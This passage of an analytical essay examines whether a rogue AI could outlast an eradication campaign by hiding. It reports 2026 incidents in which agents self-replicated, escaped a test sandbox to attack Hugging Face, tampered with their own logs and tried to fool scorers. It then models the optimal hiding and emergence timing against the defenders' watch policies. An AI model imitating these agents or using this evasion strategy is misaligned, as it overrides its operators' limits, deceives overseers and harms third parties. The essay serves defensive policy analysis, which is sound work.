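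These were controlled, simplified tests of separate skills. In an experiment reported in May 2026, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, combined the steps. An agent had to find a security weakness in another machine on a test network, break in, and start a working copy of a model there, with its software and instructions. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent, using a single data-centre graphics processor. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 33 per cent. Successful copies could then repeat the process on another machine.

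However, Opus and GPT-5.4 were copying the weights of Qwen, which anyone can download. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from the company that keeps them, and the experiment did not test that. An agent running on a closed model could spread an open model instead, but the survivors would then be copies of the open model, which was worse at copying itself.

A low success rate does not prevent growth, because a copy that fails can try another machine. At 81 per cent, each new copy takes about 1.2 attempts on average, and at 6 per cent it takes about 17. But in the illustrative model, a low success rate would lower g, because the AI spreads more slowly, and raise λ, because every failed break-in gives defenders another chance to notice something.

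Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of equally vulnerable machines. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in this simulation, or one doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit. The test machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. They also told the models to replicate, so the experiment did not test whether the models would do so unprompted. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence likened the experiment to automated cyber intrusion.

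Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes a starker warning that the world is fast approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". The experiment only weakly supports this. It measured how often copying succeeded, but whether anyone could shut the copies down depends on how long they last once defenders start looking.

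### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

Much of the evidence on the other abilities comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in environments that it meant to isolate from the internet and from each other. Agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI for it and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

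OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate by leaving notes in a shared store of software packages, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The main message board began when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents began assigning work to others, and about 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face.

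The agents took computing power instead of paying for it. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took over a computer that somebody else was renting from the cloud company Modal. But they used these machines to extend the attack, and OpenAI describes no agent copying its own weights to any of them. The model behind the agents still ran on OpenAI's processors, so OpenAI could stop it. OpenAI could not have stopped a population of agents this way if it had run copies of its weights on other machines.

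### Staying unnoticed while people look

A few months earlier, METR had asked whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about monitoring. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring measures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

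This is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, not the result of a trial in which agents tried to survive a search. The companies could also redact information or withdraw from the exercise without any announcement. Still, it is the most direct assessment of the ability that a hidden population would need most, and the conclusion in early 2026 was that the AI lacked that ability.

The agents in the July incident lasted longer than that assessment might suggest, but not because they were well hidden. OpenAI staff saw parts of the activity on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. In June they traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses these missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an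 Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes the same view in its title.

In the illustrative model, the game ends when defenders find a growing copy. In the OpenAI case, defenders found the activity three times and it continued. A realistic λ would therefore have to be the rate at which defenders find copies, understand what they have found and act on it. Once OpenAI understood the activity, it acted quickly. An alert arrived just after noon on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. OpenAI's report describes no resistance to the shutdown.

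METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it had, that some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. The cases it found were small and obvious experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones. METR found false entries in the transcripts it read, but OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones METR read.

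According to both reports, the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and there was little sign that they tried to mislead people. Feigning decline would require deceiving human investigators, probably for a long time.

The agents also wrote out their schemes in their chains of thought, the working notes that a model produces before it acts. METR was struck by how little interest they showed in disguising these. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now runs on such notes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Such monitoring helps only while the developer hosts the model, because defenders could not read the notes of a copy running on a stranger's machine. The agents' openness at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence about the value of μ outside it. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, so tests are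 an imperfect guide to how they would act elsewhere.

### Judging whether anyone is watching

A hidden AI needs accurate beliefs about the search to return at the right moment. The agents in July had poor ones. After reading the paper that describes their test, they decided that a scorer would examine their transcripts to see how they had obtained each answer. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, and submitting them would have earned full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

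They overestimated how closely their actions were watched, but at least one made the opposite mistake about its thoughts, assuming that perhaps nobody was logging them.

The agents were not good at forecasting either. The machines they worked on reset in occasional waves, and the agents wanted to know when the next wave would come. One announced a time on very little evidence, and others soon showed that it was wrong. Two large waves around midnight on 11 July caught them off guard. One agent then built an automatic system to record the resets, and METR's impression is that this revealed a minor detail of how the resets worked. So the agents could collect evidence about their surroundings for days at a time, but they drew confident conclusions from it too early.

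When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, some decided to wait. One saw an error message, wrongly guessed that the service was overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered. This was the closest the incident came to hiding and returning, but the resemblance is weak because the agent was waiting for the service to come back, not for searchers to leave.

An AI can misjudge the watch in two ways, and in the illustrative model one is far worse for the AI than the other. If a hidden AI wrongly believes that the watch has ended, starts growing and never realises its mistake, its position is worth 0.089 instead of the 0.833 it expected, a loss of nearly nine tenths. If it wrongly believes that the watch is continuing and hides for two years longer than it had to, it loses only through ageing, and its position is still worth 0.66 at the end, a loss of about a fifth.

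An AI that was unsure how long to wait would therefore do better to wait too long than not long enough. It might stay silent well after defenders had stopped watching for it, and they could easily take a quiet first year afterwards as proof that they had been right to stop.

### Keeping to a plan for months

Agents can now complete some tasks that would take people weeks, according to a June progress report from METR (2026). That figure describes how much work a task involves, and an agent may finish much faster than a person would. Waiting is a different ability, because a hidden copy would have very little to do for months or years and would then have to act at the right time without having drifted from its purpose. Neither the METR figure nor the July incident, in which many agents ran for several days, tests that ability.

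The incident does show one way a plan can outlast the agent that made it. The agent that started the main message board met another with the same task and much more computing left to use. It sent the newcomer its accumulated research notes, and the newcomer later directed work involving hundreds of other agents. A project could continue this way as long as the notes survived.

Some agents also accepted losses for the group. METR describes experiments that would likely ruin the task of whichever agent tried them but give the others useful information. One agent that still had a very large budget worried that taking part would forfeit its chance of success, but it agreed after others urged it to. A population faking its decline might depend on similar sacrifices, because copies that stay silent give up their own opportunities to act.

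But the agents were not disciplined enough for total silence. Over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. That is strong support for an attack, but if the same share agreed to go silent, up to 53 agents could stay active, and just one would be enough to break the silence. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack because it considered the activity malicious, and the others sometimes came into conflict when they tried to coordinate.

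It is even less clear whether a model would form such a plan without instructions. In an experiment led by Dawn Song at Berkeley, models secretly saved another model's weights to a different server when they thought no human was watching. Song told Fortune (2026) that the prompt had not mentioned protecting the other model. But the same article describes Google DeepMind research suggesting that earlier findings about models scheming to avoid shutdown stemmed largely from the wording of the prompts. Transformer reports that AISI had not yet seen evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Saving weights during one task is also a much smaller undertaking than waiting months to use them.

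### How the investigators decided that it was over

The July incident had several apparent endings. The dates below come from the reports by OpenAI and METR.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the software store offline, revokes the agents' credentials and builds a new store |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
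| 12 July | Many agents, including leading coordinators of the attack, stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents that remain |
| 19 July | Agents running on a different model regain administrator access to the store; OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work involving the original family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI has found one more version from that family and shuts it down |

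Message traffic collapsed late on 4 July, when the overloaded software store failed, and recovered on 8 July. No agent had been hiding until it could return, although the message counts alone look like a very short feigned decline. OpenAI had paused a number of tests, wiped the old message board and then launched new agents. It had trained their model while earlier agents were using the old board, and it found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. The habit was stored in the model's weights, so wiping the board did not remove it. Emotet similarly returned because the people who could rebuild it were still at large.

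The second decline is harder to explain. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped together. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators had gone. Hugging Face had not yet locked anyone out. METR does not know why the agents stopped, but thinks an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped at once and none had mentioned a shared deadline. It did not check the ends of the transcripts. The agents seem unlikely to have gone silent deliberately, since stopping so abruptly probably kept them from submitting the answer they had been working towards. Even so, activity fell steeply without defenders knowingly causing it, and weeks later the investigators were still inferring the reason.

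The events of 19 July show that a threat can return even if no copy of the first model survives. Agents running on a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. A search for live or stored copies of the first model would have missed this material. Before ending a campaign against a rogue AI, defenders would have to look for its tools and stolen credentials as well as its weights.

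To close the incident, responders stopped the runs, blocked the test, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and started rebuilding the compromised systems. OpenAI then shut down the whole model family and locked up its weights. These steps are better evidence that the incident is over than any number of months without a sighting, because they rest on control of the machines. But they require a complete list of where the model is running, which defenders searching other people's computers would not have.

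Even OpenAI's list had a gap. The last version kept running for six days after the report that staff had shut down all work involving the model family. It had little traffic, which presumably made it easy to overlook, and nothing suggests that it was hiding.

Outsiders have confirmed less about how the incident ended than about the attack. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR's investigation was independent, but OpenAI set the period it covered, which ended on 13 July. The investigation did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI or whether the clean-up was adequate. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

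METR tested how complete its records were for the period they covered. It tried to trace 100 random messages to transcripts, and concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But if 3 per cent of the messages had come from unknown agents, a random sample of 100 would still include none of those messages about 5 per cent of the time. A more important limit is that the test only sampled messages, and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the board. An agent that never used it would probably not appear in the data, much as a hidden copy would not appear in a record of sightings.

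METR also could not rule out that agents altered the board on 19 July, when they had the access to do so, although it thinks this unlikely. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not catch it lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Defenders in a large eradication campaign would probably need AI systems to search their records too, and would have good reason not to choose a model related to the AI they were hunting.

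### Were these agents rogue?

Many people object to describing the incident as an AI going rogue. They argue that the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked, in a test that it had secured badly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI calls the agents' actions a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test.

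Good evidence supports much of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with solvable tasks mostly did not need the board. OpenAI also found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround its public products. The incident is therefore better evidence about very persistent agents facing impossible tasks than about AI systems in ordinary use.

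But METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and it saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Some questioned whether the attack was ethical, and most carried on. These findings contradict one version of the sceptical account, the suggestion in a Fortune article a month before METR's investigation that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot.

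Part of the disagreement is about what "rogue" means. If a rogue AI must be outside anyone's control and resist attempts to regain control, these agents only partly meet the definition. They got around OpenAI's barriers, but they stopped when OpenAI ended their runs. METR's term "rogue deployment" does not settle the matter either. OpenAI had started the runs and knew they were going on, but it did not know about or permit what the agents were doing in them.

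How far ahead the agents' aims reach matters more for defenders deciding when to stop a watch. An agent that wants only to pass a test has nothing to gain after the test is over. Suppose its run lasts five days on average and it places no value on anything later. In the illustrative model, its discount rate, r, is then about 6 a month. Hiding can be worthwhile only if λ, the rate at which defenders find growing copies, is greater than μ + r. Defenders would therefore have to find growing copies at a rate of more than 6 a month, or within five days on average. At the λ of 0.5 used in the example, such an agent would never hide.

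If the sceptics are right about the agents' motives, July's agents were poor candidates for feigned decline because their task was short, not because somebody assigned it. A commenter on a repost of the Planned Obsolescence article points out that hiding information can help a system that is simply trying very hard to complete a task. An agent with a year-long task would have a much lower r than one with a five-day task, and so more reason to wait out a search that stood in its way.

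The agents' loyalty to each other could have the same effect. METR used an AI classifier to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent with the second motive may still care about what happens after its own run ends, and its r would then depend on how long the group expects to last.

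## Does a random or secret end date remove the reward for hiding?

An AI with a reason to wait out a search also needs some idea of when the search will end. Defenders could try to keep it from knowing this by holding a monthly lottery to decide whether to stop watching, by stopping without telling anyone, or by continuing to watch but checking at unpredictable times. These methods have very different effects. A lottery can leave a hidden AI better off than a published end date would, and unpredictable checks can keep it hidden without ever finding it. The illustrative model shows why, using the same invented rates as before.

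### A lottery whose result the AI can see

A memoryless end date has the same chance of arriving each month, however long the watch has lasted. If the watch lasts M months on average, that chance is about 1/M a month. Suppose that the AI learns at once when the watch ends. Until then its hidden copies face the monthly cost of waiting, k, which is 0.03 and covers both discovery and obsolescence. The watch therefore ends before either of those with probability (1/M)/(1/M + k). Growing without a watch is worth g/(g + r), or 0.833, so hiding until the draw is worth

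[g/(g + r)]/(1 + kM).

With a fixed, published date M months away, hiding was worth

[g/(g + r)] × exp(−kM).

The longest fixed watch that the AI would sit out from beginning to end is M = 72.6 months. At that M, the AI's position is worth 0.094 under the fixed date and 0.262 under the lottery. The two watches cost the same on average if the AI is already gone, but the lottery nearly triples its chance of escape if it isn't.

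A simpler lottery shows where the difference comes from. Suppose defenders toss a coin and end the watch today on heads or in 145 months on tails. The average is still 72.6 months. Heads raises the value of the AI's position from 0.094 to 0.833, while tails lowers it only to 0.089, because the AI can always get about that much by growing at once. Before the toss, its position is therefore worth 0.46 on average. The memoryless lottery is less extreme, but it would still end half of all watches within 50 months, and those early endings help the AI more than the late ones hurt it.

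Hiding stops paying only when the lottery's average length reaches

M = (R − 1)/k

where R is 8.83, the ratio that also determined the hiding period for a fixed date. The answer is 261 months, or almost 22 years. A fixed watch brings the AI's position down to the same value in 72.6 months, so the lottery has to last 3.6 times as long on average to do as well.

The extra years do benefit defenders. A memoryless watch lacks the known final stretch of a fixed watch, in which the AI should go quiet. If it averages more than 261 months, the AI always does better by growing than by hiding, so silence remains evidence that the AI is gone. Starting from a 50 per cent chance that the AI has survived, a year without a sighting or an escape would reduce that chance to 0.14 per cent. However, an AI driven to grow has about a 9 per cent chance of escaping.

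But after that quiet year, the defenders would be almost certain that the AI was gone, and the lottery would still have an average of 261 months to run, because its chance of ending is the same every month. They would be under great pressure to abandon it. An AI that expected them to give in after about six years would hide, just as it would if the lottery had been shorter from the start. Holding the draw only after quiet months would also bring back some of the reward for hiding.

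The average length needed is (λ − k)/[(g + r)k]. Doubling λ, the rate at which defenders find growing copies, raises this average from 261 months to 539. Changing λ made much less difference when the end date was fixed. Raising μ, the rate at which defenders find hidden copies, from 0.02 to 0.10 cuts the average to 59 months. If μ is zero, the lottery would have to last 68 years on average.

### An end that nobody announces

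Suppose that defenders keep their end date secret. The AI then has to guess the date, whether they picked it at random or chose it carefully. Suppose also that it correctly expects a memoryless date with an average of 72.6 months.

The AI has to choose how long to hide before it starts growing. With each month it waits, the watch is more likely to have ended, but defenders may find its copies in the meantime and the AI gets older. Let w be 1/M, the monthly rate at which the watch ends. If the AI hides for T months and then grows, its position at the start is worth

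0.107 × exp(−(k + w)T) + 0.833 × exp(−rT) × [w/(μ + w)] × [1 − exp(−(μ + w)T)].

The first part covers cases where the watch is still running when the AI emerges. In these cases, growing is worth 0.107, slightly more than the 0.089 under an endless watch, because the watch may end before anyone finds the AI. The second part covers cases where the watch has already ended.

The total is highest when T is 32.5 months. The AI then emerges with a 55 per cent chance that defenders are still watching. Based on elapsed time alone, it would estimate 64 per cent, but not having been found is weak evidence that nobody is watching. After it emerges, it should keep growing, because each further month without discovery is much stronger evidence that nobody is watching.

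The AI's position is worth 0.19 under this plan, compared with 0.26 if it could see the end of the watch and 0.107 if it grew at once. Secrecy therefore removes almost half of what the AI gains by hiding. It works because the AI sometimes emerges too soon, and defenders then find it about 87 per cent of the time before it escapes, becomes obsolete or outlasts the watch.

This calculation assumes that hidden copies are safe from discovery once the watch is over. If they kept disappearing at the rate μ, perhaps because owners replace their machines, the AI would hide for only 17.4 months and emerge with a 79 per cent chance that the watch was still running. Its position would be worth 0.155, so it would still gain by hiding.

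The table compares the different kinds of end date and returns to the assumption that μ applies only while the watch lasts.

| Average length of the watch | Value to the AI: fixed, published date | Value to the AI: random date it can see | Value to the AI: random, secret date | Time the AI hides if the date is secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 months | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 21.5 months |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 27.3 months |
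| 72.6 months | 0.094 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 32.5 months |
| 120 months | 0.089 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 28.9 months |
| 261 months | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.094 | None |

A secret random end date is better for defenders than a published fixed one only if the watch is short. The two are about equal when the watch averages 33 months. In longer watches, the AI gains more from the chance that a random date falls early than it loses from not knowing the date.

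Secrecy also does not change the 261-month threshold. An AI that is growing does the same thing whether or not the watch has ended, so it gains nothing from knowing. If growing at once is the best plan when the AI can see the watch end, keeping the end secret does not change that.

### Could defenders keep the secret?

Much of an eradication campaign happens in public. People will notice when governments restore the networks they had cut. Defenders could still keep the end date secret by continuing the surveillance for an undisclosed period afterward. But an AI would learn from the restored networks that the campaign had entered a new stage, and it might reasonably guess that the surveillance would end soon.

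Many people would have to know that the watch had ended, though. Analysts move to other jobs, companies remove monitoring equipment, and legislatures approve budgets. If a hundred organisations know and each leaks at a rate of 0.001 a month, the first leak comes after ten months on average, just as it would for a hundred groups of AI copies trying to stay silent.

Keeping the end of the watch secret does little good if the news leaks ten months later. The AI could hide until it heard a reliable report that the watch was over, and the delay would set it back by only ten months of ageing. With an average watch of 72.6 months, that plan is worth 0.24 to the AI, nearly as much as the 0.26 it could get if the end were visible. Defenders could make leaks less useful by spreading false reports that they had stopped, but those reports would also mislead the public and the allied governments whose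 help they need.

Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to convince the AI that they will watch for long. Outsiders can check whether a government is keeping to a published date but not a secret one, so the AI would have to judge the length of the watch from the defenders' incentives. Those incentives favour stopping early when the watch is expensive and sightings have ceased. If the AI expected the watch to last 13.4 months on average, the length the standard rule recommended, it would hide for 21.5 months, and its position would be worth 0.48.

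An AI might also overestimate how much it is being watched, but defenders who rely on such mistakes cannot be sure which one it will make or what it will do as a result. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents overestimated how closely their work would be checked, and this mistake led them to attack another company.

### Checks at random while the watch continues

Random checks during a continuing watch are a different policy from a random or secret end date, because they don't determine when the watch will end. The model already includes something like them in λ, the constant rate at which defenders find growing copies, at moments the AI can't predict. Random checks add a way to save money, since defenders may be able to discourage growth without looking all the time.

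A game lasting a single period shows how often they have to check. The AI either grows or stays hidden. Staying hidden gains it nothing and costs it nothing. Growing gains it 1 if defenders don't notice and loses it f if they catch it. A check catches a growing population with probability d. If defenders check with probability c, growing is worth, on average,

(1 − cd) − cdf

and it stops being worthwhile when

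c = 1/[d(1 + f)].

Suppose a check works 80 per cent of the time (d = 0.8) and the AI's loss from being caught equals its gain from growing undetected (f = 1). Defenders then have to check with a probability of 62.5 per cent to discourage growth. If f were 3, about 31 per cent would be enough. If f were zero, even checking in every period would not discourage growth, because the checks would miss one time in five and the AI would lose nothing if caught.

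For a smuggler, f might be a fine or a prison sentence. A rogue AI that defenders intend to remove in any case can lose only the prospects it would have had by staying hidden. As before, V is the value of those prospects, on a scale where escape is worth 1. An AI that grows risks V to gain 1 − V, so f is V/(1 − V) and the required checking probability becomes (1 − V)/d. In the example, where f is 1, the AI thinks it has an even chance of eventual escape if it stays hidden. If V were only 0.089, its value under an endless steady watch, the required checking probability would be 114 per cent, which is impossible.

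Checks are therefore best at deterring an AI that still hopes to outlast them. An AI without that hope would gamble on growth, and defenders would usually catch it. Defenders who want to draw the AI out of hiding should take away its hope and accept some risk of escape. If they cannot accept that risk, they can deter growth instead, but the hidden copies then survive, and the AI can grow as soon as the checks stop.

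### What happens when the inspections run out

The mathematics of such checks comes from arms control. Dresher's 1962 RAND memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, restate the problem with a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler may act on one of several days, knows how many inspections the inspector has left, and learns of each inspection as it happens.

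If both sides choose afresh each day, both choose at random in equilibrium. An inspector who was sure that the smuggler would comply would save the inspection for another day, and a smuggler who knew that would smuggle. Michael Maschler, who studied the problem after Dresher, let the inspector commit to a probability in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this idea, known as inspector leadership, to offenders who may act several times. The inspector checks exactly as often as before, but the offender now complies for as long as any inspections remain. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel or similar device with verifiable odds to determine whether to inspect, because an inspector who trusted the offender to comply would otherwise prefer to skip the visit.

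Suppose that the inspector can inspect only once in three periods and that an offender's penalty equals the gain from an undetected violation. Under von Stengel's formulas, the inspector inspects in the first or second period a quarter of the time each, and in the third half the time. Under leadership, the offender waits for the inspection and then violates if any periods are left. The offender therefore violates half the time, and the inspector never catches the violation.

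Although the inspector randomizes perfectly, the offender can see when the inspections are used up. It can therefore hide until the last inspection is over, just as a rogue AI could hide until the watch ends.

Ferguson and Melolidakis work out a case that is worse for the inspector. A company has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one in the river each day for 20 days. The company loses 1 unit if it is caught and half a unit for each load it disposes of legally. The inspector can watch the river on only one day. The inspector's best strategy is to use that inspection with probability one half on the first day and, if it is still unused, with the same probability on each following day. A lower probability would not deter dumping that day. The inspection therefore lasts about two days on average, and the company can dump freely after that, because a limited number of random checks deters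 only until the checks are used up.

One of von Stengel's results is more encouraging for defenders who cannot see what hidden copies have been doing. If the penalty is always proportional to the gain from the next violation, the best inspection plan doesn't depend on how many violations the offender intends or whether earlier ones succeeded. The result also assumes that inspections never miss a violation in progress.

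### When a timetable works better

Whether random timing is best depends on what the inspector wants. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who inspects a firm and publishes what it finds. Keeping quality high is costly for the firm, and the public learns the true quality only from inspections. If the regulator wants only to keep the firm working, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. A firm that knew the date could neglect quality after one inspection and make an effort just before the next. If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's quality, scheduled reviews are better, because it learns little from an inspection that comes soon after the previous one.

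When both aims matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" with no inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times, at a constant rate.

People hunting a rogue AI want both to discourage growth, which unpredictable checks can help with, and to find out whether any copies are left. The second aim calls for a thorough search for dormant copies. Surprise probably adds little to that search, because a hidden copy is already doing all it can to avoid discovery. Long breaks between checks would be dangerous. Neglect in a firm takes time to do harm and may still show at the next inspection, but if an AI escapes during a break, the next check comes too late. With g at 0.05, three months without checks would give a growing population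 a 14 per cent chance of escape.

The possibility of escape is also a reason to prefer random checks to regular ones. Suppose every check is certain to find a population that has been growing since the last one. If the checks come exactly a year apart, the AI can start growing just after one of them and has a 45 per cent chance of escaping before the next. If they come at random but still average one a year, its chance is 38 per cent whenever it starts. (Both figures ignore obsolescence.) The chance is lower with random checks because an early check hurts the AI more than a late one helps it, much as an early end to the watch helped it more than a late end hurt it. With monthly checks, the two chances would differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

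Other models of employment and regulation reach different answers. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) lets an employer choose the form of monitoring as well as its timing, and finds that the best monitoring produces rare but informative signals at random. If the employer wants sustained effort, bad news leads to immediate dismissal, and the signals become rarer and more accurate over time. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find that a regulator gets the most compliance by inspecting at regular intervals. But in their model the inspected party may report its own failures, and the regulator suspends inspections while it does so. Their argument for regular inspections does not apply to a rogue AI in hiding, because it would not report itself.

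Proposals for inspecting AI companies use much the same reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers several ways to time outside reviews of developers, including random, unannounced checks. It warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to curate documents or influence its staff, and notes that nuclear, food and drug inspectors already make unannounced visits. Those inspectors know which sites to visit, but defenders looking for hidden copies would have to choose places as well as times, and they would learn very little from checking the wrong machine.

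A memoryless schedule also takes care to arrange, because inspectors can't be everywhere and any pattern in their movements may help the AI predict them. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a planning problem with five inspectors, where each site should be inspected every five days on average. The planners reject any timetable if a statistical test can tell the gaps between visits apart from memoryless ones, so the chance of a visit doesn't depend on how many a site has already had.

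### Random checks on a real computer

*PowerAlert* shows what random checks can achieve against an attacker that hides part of the time. The system is a small external device that sends a computer a new test program at random moments. The program examines part of the computer's core memory, while the device measures the processor's electric current to check that the program is running without tampering. In a ten-day simulation, the checks came every one to three minutes on average.

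Each check covers only 2,331 bytes out of about 200 megabytes, so it has about a one in 90,000 chance of including any given altered byte. With a check every minute, an attacker that had altered one byte and never hid would have about a 15 per cent chance of being caught in ten days. Over a year, the chance would be 99.7 per cent, so even tiny checks are enough if they continue and the attacker stays active.

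An attacker is harder to catch while it hides, but it also can't do anything. In the simulation, an attacker trying to stay unnoticed had to be inactive up to 70 per cent of the time. Even then, its chance of being caught within a year would be about 83 per cent if its inactive periods were unrelated to the times of the checks. This is a serious obstacle for an AI that has to be active to spread.

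However, the attacker can see every check, while the device cannot distinguish a hidden attacker from a clean machine. At one check a minute, an attacker that stayed inactive for a year would pass about 525,600 checks, and the device's records would look the same as if the attacker had never been there.

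## Does a watch that never ends remove it?

A rogue AI that stays inactive through a year of checks gains nothing unless the checks then stop or weaken. If defenders promise never to stop checking, and the AI believes them, it has no reason to hide. Such a promise would be much harder to keep than to make, but the illustrative model, with the same invented rates as before, shows what it would achieve.

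### A steady watch at any strength

Suppose that defenders will go on finding growing copies at the rate λ forever. Next month then offers the AI exactly what this month does, so it gains nothing by putting growth off. Hiding for T months and then growing is worth

[g/(g + λ + r)] × exp(−kT)

which is highest when T is zero. With the cost of waiting, k, at 0.03 a month, a year in hiding costs the AI 30 per cent of its prospects and brings it nothing in return.

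The argument holds for any value of λ, so a weak permanent watch removes the reward for hiding as completely as a strong one. But a weaker watch makes growing more attractive to the AI, raising its value from 0.089 when λ is 0.5 to 0.161 when it is 0.25 and 0.313 when it is 0.1. When λ is 0.1, an AI that never hid would have nearly a one in three chance of escape.

A strong permanent watch also brings a quick outcome. When λ is 0.5, a growing population lasts less than two months on average before it escapes, goes out of date or is defeated by the defenders, who win 89 per cent of the time. As with the long lottery, a year without a sighting or an escape would cut a 50 per cent chance of survival to 0.14 per cent. When λ is 0.1, the same year would cut it only to 14 per cent.

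### A lower watch in place of none

Governments are unlikely to pay for a full watch forever. They might run it for some years and then cut it to a lower level, λ2, that they intend to keep. After the cut the watch is steady again, so surviving copies grow, and the AI's position is worth g/(g + λ2 + r). Before the cut, hiding is better than growing whenever the position is worth more than g/(g + λ − μ), the same threshold as for a watch that ends. Hidden copies lose value at the rate k while they wait, so they hide for the last

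s = (1/k) × ln[(g + λ − μ)/(g + λ2 + r)]

months before the cut.

| Permanent level after the cut (λ2) | Time the AI hides before the cut | Value to the AI at the cut | Value to the AI at the start, if the full watch lasts two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6 months | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 39.9 months | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 17.9 months | 0.16 | 0.089 |
| 0.47 | 0 months | 0.094 | 0.089 |

The AI hides because it expects vigilance to fall. If λ falls by no more than μ + r, which is 0.03 here, the AI gains nothing by hiding. A larger cut gives it some reason to hide, but even a watch at a fifth of full strength lowers its prospects under a two-year campaign from 0.41 to 0.15. Ending active removal while keeping a watch is therefore very different from ending both, although a government might announce either as the end of the campaign. The remaining watch has to include people who can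 act on an alarm, because without them λ2 is effectively zero, however good the sensors are.

Defenders could also lower the watch gradually. Hidden copies lose 3 per cent of their value each month, so the AI gains nothing by waiting for a weaker watch as long as g + λ − μ shrinks by no more than 3 per cent a month. At exactly that pace, λ would fall from 0.5 to 0.34 after one year and 0.23 after two. After 72.6 months it would be 0.03, and defenders could then switch the watch off. The AI would be indifferent between growing and hiding throughout, and if defenders lowered the watch slightly more slowly, it would do better to grow.

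So in the model a watch can end without rewarding the AI for hiding, if it fades slowly enough. If effort is proportional to λ, the fading watch takes 37 per cent of the effort of a full watch of the same length, and the AI's position at the start is worth 0.094 under both. But the calculation assumes μ stays at 0.02 while λ falls. The same analysts would probably look for both kinds of copy, and if cuts lowered μ too, the AI would lose less by waiting and the watch would have to fade more slowly.

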